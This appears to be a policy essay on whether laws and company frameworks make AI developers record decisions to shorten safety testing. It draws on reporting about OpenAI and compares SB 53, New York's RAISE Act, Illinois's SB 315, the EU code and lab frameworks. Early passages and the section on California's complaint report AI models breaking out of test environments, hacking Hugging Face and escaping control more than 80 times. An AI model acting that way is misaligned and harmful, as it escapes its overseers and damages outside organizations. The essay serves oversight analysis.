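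*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a Times story carried by Business Standard, reports that executives told those employees the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response to their warnings. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organizations.

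The GPT-4o exchange is the kind of evidence an investigator would want. Employees warned executives about the problem before the harm, and the executives replied, so it was not an unrecorded default. The executives apparently had the power to slow the tests, and they knew about the problem because the employees had just told them.

But the executives answered a question about safety with a deadline. As the Times describes it, their reply didn't compare alternatives, such as delaying one model or disconnecting the test machines from the internet until the monitoring improved, or state what risk the company was accepting. On this evidence, the executives gave an order to meet the date rather than making a considered decision about risk.

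Even a short reply can record how someone weighed a risk. An executive could have written, "We'll have weaker monitoring for three weeks. I think a breakout is unlikely, and I'd rather accept that risk than delay the release." That might have been a terrible judgment, but the employees could have challenged it, and investigators could now compare it with what happened.

The full thread may contain a sentence like that. The Times paraphrased the executives instead of quoting them. It said its reporters had viewed messages in which employees raised their worries, but it didn't make clear whether the reporters also read the replies or heard about them from the employees. The executives could also have discussed the risk in a meeting. Ruling out either possibility would require the thread, the calendar and any notes.

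The emails may also not be evidence of compressed testing. The employees complained about monitoring, not the length of the tests, and the published accounts don't show whether OpenAI had originally planned to monitor more closely.

*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the news site Ifeng, gives a fuller account of the story. Employees told the Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman wasn't deeply involved. An investigator could therefore start with Brockman's and Stuckey's inboxes, though this doesn't prove that either man wrote the replies.

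OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to security, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He said it was improving its practices, recognized that it had to move faster, and had slowed some of its AI development. In the reply as Ifeng reports it, he didn't explain why the executives put the release date first.

By contrast, OpenAI announced on September 28, the day before the Times story, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). So warnings from researchers can stop a launch at OpenAI. But the company made this choice after a public scandal and during several investigations, so it is weak evidence of how executives had weighed warnings months earlier.

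Leaks also tend to contain the worst exchanges. Suppose executives at a careful company receive 50 safety warnings a year and answer 5% of them only by citing a deadline. The chance of at least one such answer in a year is about 92%. At a careless company that answers half its warnings this way, the chance is practically 100%. A leaker could find a damning email at either company, so finding one barely helps outsiders tell which company is careful.

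A warning chosen at random would be much more informative, because the careless company would be ten times as likely to reply with only a deadline. The two employees said that colleagues had raised concerns for months, and that OpenAI ignored them or acted too slowly each time. If so, the exchange was typical. To check, an investigator would need all the warnings from that period and the replies to them, including any warnings that led executives to change a plan.

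### California's complaint about withheld records

State investigators can demand such records. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed documents on the Hugging Face attack and the tests behind it, due by September 14, 2026. He also sought the names of anyone who had raised concerns about the training beforehand (Gizmodo, 2026). That request might cover the employees who wrote the emails, depending on which tests worried them.

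California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the company for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. The lawsuit is mainly about the security of OpenAI's tests, but in it Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation.

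The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists what OpenAI had produced: "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. Johnson (2026) reported the same allegations in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* and asked OpenAI for comment.

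Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). He didn't specify in his statement which documents OpenAI handed over.

Complaints present one side's case, and California made its allegations "on information and belief," meaning that it believes them but may not know them firsthand. The state has more direct knowledge than usual about the subpoenas, because Bonta's lawyers know what their office received. "Smattering" and "self-serving" are their opinions, but a judge could check the figure of a few dozen redacted messages by counting them.

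The list includes no internal messages. If it is complete, newspaper reporters had seen internal emails about OpenAI's testing that the state's investigators still hadn't received seven weeks later. The subpoenas may not have asked for those emails, or OpenAI may have been contesting the request.

Seven weeks is also a short time for a large company to search its files, and lawyers often hand over documents in batches, so a thin first batch could mean either obstruction or slow work. If the company refused to describe the other incidents, as the state claims, that would be harder to excuse.

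According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. This gives some support to Pusateri's claim of cooperation, but the total doesn't show what anyone knew or decided in each case.

California also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The alert logs, and the messages people sent after reading them, should show whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them.

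Representative Casar (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI that it hadn't answered key questions he sent on August 10, including one about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. He also wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity twice before the attack, and that the evaluations continued both times. An exception record would have shown whether anyone approved continuing, and on what grounds.

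Withheld records are much weaker evidence than missing ones, because outsiders don't know what is in them. OpenAI's lawyers could be holding back careful risk assessments because the documents include trade secrets or details useful to hackers, or because they could help the plaintiffs in the company's other lawsuits.

### Why the evidence is mostly about OpenAI

OpenAI has faced Musk, dozens of families and several states in court, and its former directors and employees have talked to reporters. Few AI companies have had so many people with a motive and a legal right to examine their files. A developer with no staff leaks or disputes between founders could have a better reputation than OpenAI even if its records were worse.

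Three other developers, Google, Meta and Anthropic, have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, according to Ifeng's account of the Times story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the newspaper that OpenAI's safety measures seemed very bad, but that its competitors' weren't much better. Anthropic's public log of its own lapses is useful, but the company chose what to include, and nobody was cross-examined about it.

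The Musk trial was especially lopsided because his lawyers questioned OpenAI's current and former leaders under oath, while xAI's launches received much less attention. When OpenAI's lawyers raised the comparison, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

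## What laws and company rules require developers to record

Lawsuits and leaks expose only companies that someone has a reason to sue or embarrass, while a legal duty to keep records could apply to every large developer. Arden and Brook, the hypothetical developers that each cut testing from six weeks to one, are a useful case for checking whether today's rules would produce a record that testing was shortened, who shortened it and why.

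### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company reviews test results when it decides to release a model, how it uses outside testers, and how it makes sure staff carry out the process. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said in the article by Forlini that it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are."

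The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report.

If SB 53 had applied in early 2025, Google would have had trouble justifying the 22-day wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, assuming the model was above the computing threshold. The law exempts giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it, but a release to hundreds of millions of people hardly fits that exemption. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" wouldn't have been enough either, because the law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, not by whether a better model exists.

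Arden and Brook would each have to publish a report on launch day, and each could summarize the 28 evaluations it completed. Neither would have to list the 12 it skipped, say how long it had planned to test, or name whoever approved the release. If their frameworks promise only "appropriate evaluations", the two reports could be identical.

If the frameworks promise a trial with biologists, both companies have broken the law by skipping it. Arden's careful decision would be no defense, and its exception record would help the state prove the violation.

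SB 53's only record-keeping rule requires a company that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule doesn't cover test plans, calendars or internal messages, and the company has no routine duty to show the state its decision papers. The California attorney general can subpoena those papers, as he did with OpenAI, but he can't obtain messages that no longer exist. He also says his office is monitoring whether the rest of the industry complies with state law.

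The law's whistleblower rules could produce better evidence. A large developer must let employees who work on the most serious risks report anonymously that the company has violated the law or created a specific and substantial danger. The company must update the employee monthly and show the reports and its responses to officers and directors at least quarterly. Brook's testing lead could have used this process to record a dated objection, although the directors might not have seen it until after the launch. The process might not have covered her complaint if she only thought the schedule was unwise.

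SB 53 also makes after-the-fact justifications riskier, because it bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they followed their frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost $20 million, so the largest fine for one violation equals the cost of about eight hours of delay. The company might worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

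A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. Brook could therefore drop the biologists' trial on Monday, launch on Tuesday and announce the change four weeks later. The statute is unclear about which version would apply to the launch.

Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. California said even the Hugging Face hack didn't meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

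### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have helped investigators much more, by requiring developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

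In March 2026, the state amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, which has no such duty to record tests. The maximum penalty for a first violation is now $1 million.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California has no equivalent. Depending on how far the rulemaking power extends, the New York office might be able to require exception records without a new law.

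Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

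According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor must check whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The public gets a summary and regulators get a redacted version. The act also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

An auditor with good access could tell Arden from Brook. She could compare the original test plans with the logs, notice 12 missing evaluations at each company, and ask who had approved leaving them out. Arden would show her the chief executive's note. Brook would have nothing to show her, but this would break its framework only if the framework required such a note. She might still report the missing approval as a material gap.

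An annual audit may come many months after a launch, and the auditor may not examine every release. Suppose a company launches 12 models in a year and compresses the testing of two. If the auditor picks three launches at random, she has a 45% chance of picking at least one of those two.

The audits could also change before many have been done. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois must name any federal rules at least as strict as its own, and companies could then meet the federal rules instead, including for audits.

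### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a record of the decision itself. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as one way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. The act's duties for these models took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission could enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

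A company that signs the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts one of the most powerful models on the European market. The report has to include:

- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision

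The company may submit the full report, including the description of its tests, up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. But it must immediately submit an interim report that contains its reasons for releasing the model.

This covers much of what makes a considered risk decision. The company has to state the remaining risk and explain how it made its choice, and the AI Office has a copy from around launch day that the company can't quietly change. But the code doesn't specifically require the company to compare releasing with delaying, or to list the tests it dropped from its plan. Brook could still have a lawyer write a plausible justification the night before.

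Arden and Brook each had about five business days with the final checkpoint, while the code's benchmark is at least 20 for most evaluations. The benchmark is not a compulsory waiting period, so either company could argue that its earlier tests made up the difference.

Companies must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, results and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of key decisions about risk, but can wait to compile that information until the AI Office asks for it. An investigator would therefore have to check whether a record of a decision was written at the time of the launch or in response to the request.

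Most of this material goes only to regulators. Where the code calls for publication, developers need only publish a summary, so outsiders may still not be able to tell whether testing was compressed.

### What companies require of themselves

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, the document criticized for lacking risk tiers, to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code. In it, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold. It also promises to consider advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

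OpenAI's framework treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is sensible for a one-week test, but the framework doesn't call for a wider safety margin when testers had less time than planned. It also sets no minimum testing period and doesn't require OpenAI to record exceptions.

The new framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that, under the 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and leadership makes the final decision. If the group asked for more tests and leadership refused, the written recommendation would show that someone had considered a real alternative.

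OpenAI promises to review its governance framework at least every 12 months, and that review might also reveal a shortened test. If the company finds that it hasn't followed the EU code, it will write a plan to fix the problem. The plan would be useful evidence of a lapse, but it could arrive a year after the launch.

OpenAI can write more exact rules. After the Hugging Face attack, it made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing needed. A testing rule could be just as exact, for example by giving testers ten working days with the final checkpoint unless a named executive approves fewer in writing. The planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could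 add such a rule, but OpenAI was still using the existing version when it rated Astra in September.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was clearer about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then shared it and the Capability Report behind it with the board before going ahead. Staff could report violations anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board about any that posed a material risk. Anthropic also promised an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Under this policy, Arden's directors would have seen the decision in time. But the policy set no minimum number of testing days, and a cut to testing that broke none of its rules wouldn't have counted as a violation. Anthropic has since revised the policy and now publishes periodic Risk Reports.

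Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a safety case (a written argument that the risks are acceptable) for models that had reached one of its danger levels. A corporate governance body had to find the argument adequate before general release, but the framework named no individual. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Neither company set a minimum testing time or required a record of each skipped test.

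The table compares these rules. The company frameworks are the versions described above, some of which have since changed.

| Rule | Main record | Who approves a release | Minimum testing time | Would it reveal a shortened test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework, and a report by launch day | The company decides | None | Only if the framework promised the missing test |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published framework | The company decides | None | Probably no more than in California |
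| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Framework, launch report and annual audit | The company decides | None | Possibly, if the auditor examines that launch |
| EU code of practice | Model report with reasons for release | The company decides, but must explain how | None, but 20 business days is a benchmark | In part; regulators would see the reasons |
| OpenAI | Written justification of the remaining risk | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | None | Not necessarily |
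| Anthropic, May 2025 | Capability Report shared with the board | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None | Only if the cut broke the policy |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety case for models at a danger level | A corporate governance body | None | Not necessarily |
| Meta, February 2025 | Risk assessment | A leadership team | None | Not necessarily |

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the rules for these visits cover talks with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The program could reveal more than any of OpenAI's written rules, because assessors working on site might hear about a shortened test long before an annual auditor would. But it is a voluntary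 pilot, and its stated purpose is to evaluate models and safeguards, not release decisions.

### Whether the law should require more

The case for stricter duties starts with the need to verify what companies claim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to build its capacity for evaluation, and they expect many governments to want assurance that a model was appropriately tested for safety before release. Several contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including one at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives incident reports.

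*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports this reading, because California receives summaries and incident reports but nobody has to inspect the tests behind them.

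An inspector can't check whether a company finished its planned tests unless the plan still exists. Illinois's audits will therefore be more useful at companies that keep their original plans and log every cut to them.

California may soon go further. A state report released on November 18, 2026, days after the state sued OpenAI, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes two recently signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors. The report's recommendations are not yet law, but if adopted, they would give outside testers their own dated records of each model.

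OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal concerns security and monitoring for serious incidents, and wouldn't require the company to record why it shortened a test.

Annual audits remain contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. Cost is a stronger objection to some duties than to others. If each of Arden's 12 exception entries took half an hour to write, the register would take six hours. An outside audit costs far more, and good auditors may be scarce at first. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended SB 315 after Anthropic and others raised concerns about auditors' qualifications, the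 scope of the audits and the protection of proprietary information.

Stricter rules could also delay useful products. AI companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all, according to a June 2026 study by Lidiard and colleagues listed on the page for GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), though this doesn't show that recording duties caused the delays. A compulsory 20-day test could hold up even a minor update, whereas a company can write an exception record in the same week it launches.

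Paperwork written for auditors is a more serious problem. If every launch needs a signed justification, companies will produce one for every launch, and some executives will sign without reading. In the earlier example, an entry in the register was much weaker evidence of a real decision once 30% of defaults also had one. Regulators could limit this by asking for supporting calendar entries and test logs as well as the memo, and by checking whether anyone completed the postponed tests.

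SB 53 may also encourage companies to promise less, because a developer risks a fine if it promises a six-week trial with biologists and runs out of time, but risks almost nothing if it promises "appropriate evaluations." OpenAI's governance framework already says that the company "may" seek outside input, though nobody has shown that fear of penalties explains the wording. Enforcing companies' own promises more strictly, without setting a minimum for what they must promise, would make vague promises even more attractive.

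A law could avoid this problem by penalizing a missing record instead of a missing test. A developer would file its test plan with a regulator before final testing began, and could depart from the plan if someone with authority recorded the reason before launch. Arden would then have complied and Brook would not, whereas under SB 53 both developers or neither could be in violation. The regulator would still need to set a minimum standard for the plan, or companies would file empty ones.

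Even then, a frank record could hurt the company that wrote it. If Arden's model harmed someone, the family's lawyers would show the jury a note in which the chief executive accepted a 2% chance of a serious flaw. Other companies might therefore discuss such risks aloud and write down as little as the law allowed. Legislators could encourage candor by barring plaintiffs from using the records, but people harmed by a rushed release would then lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew.
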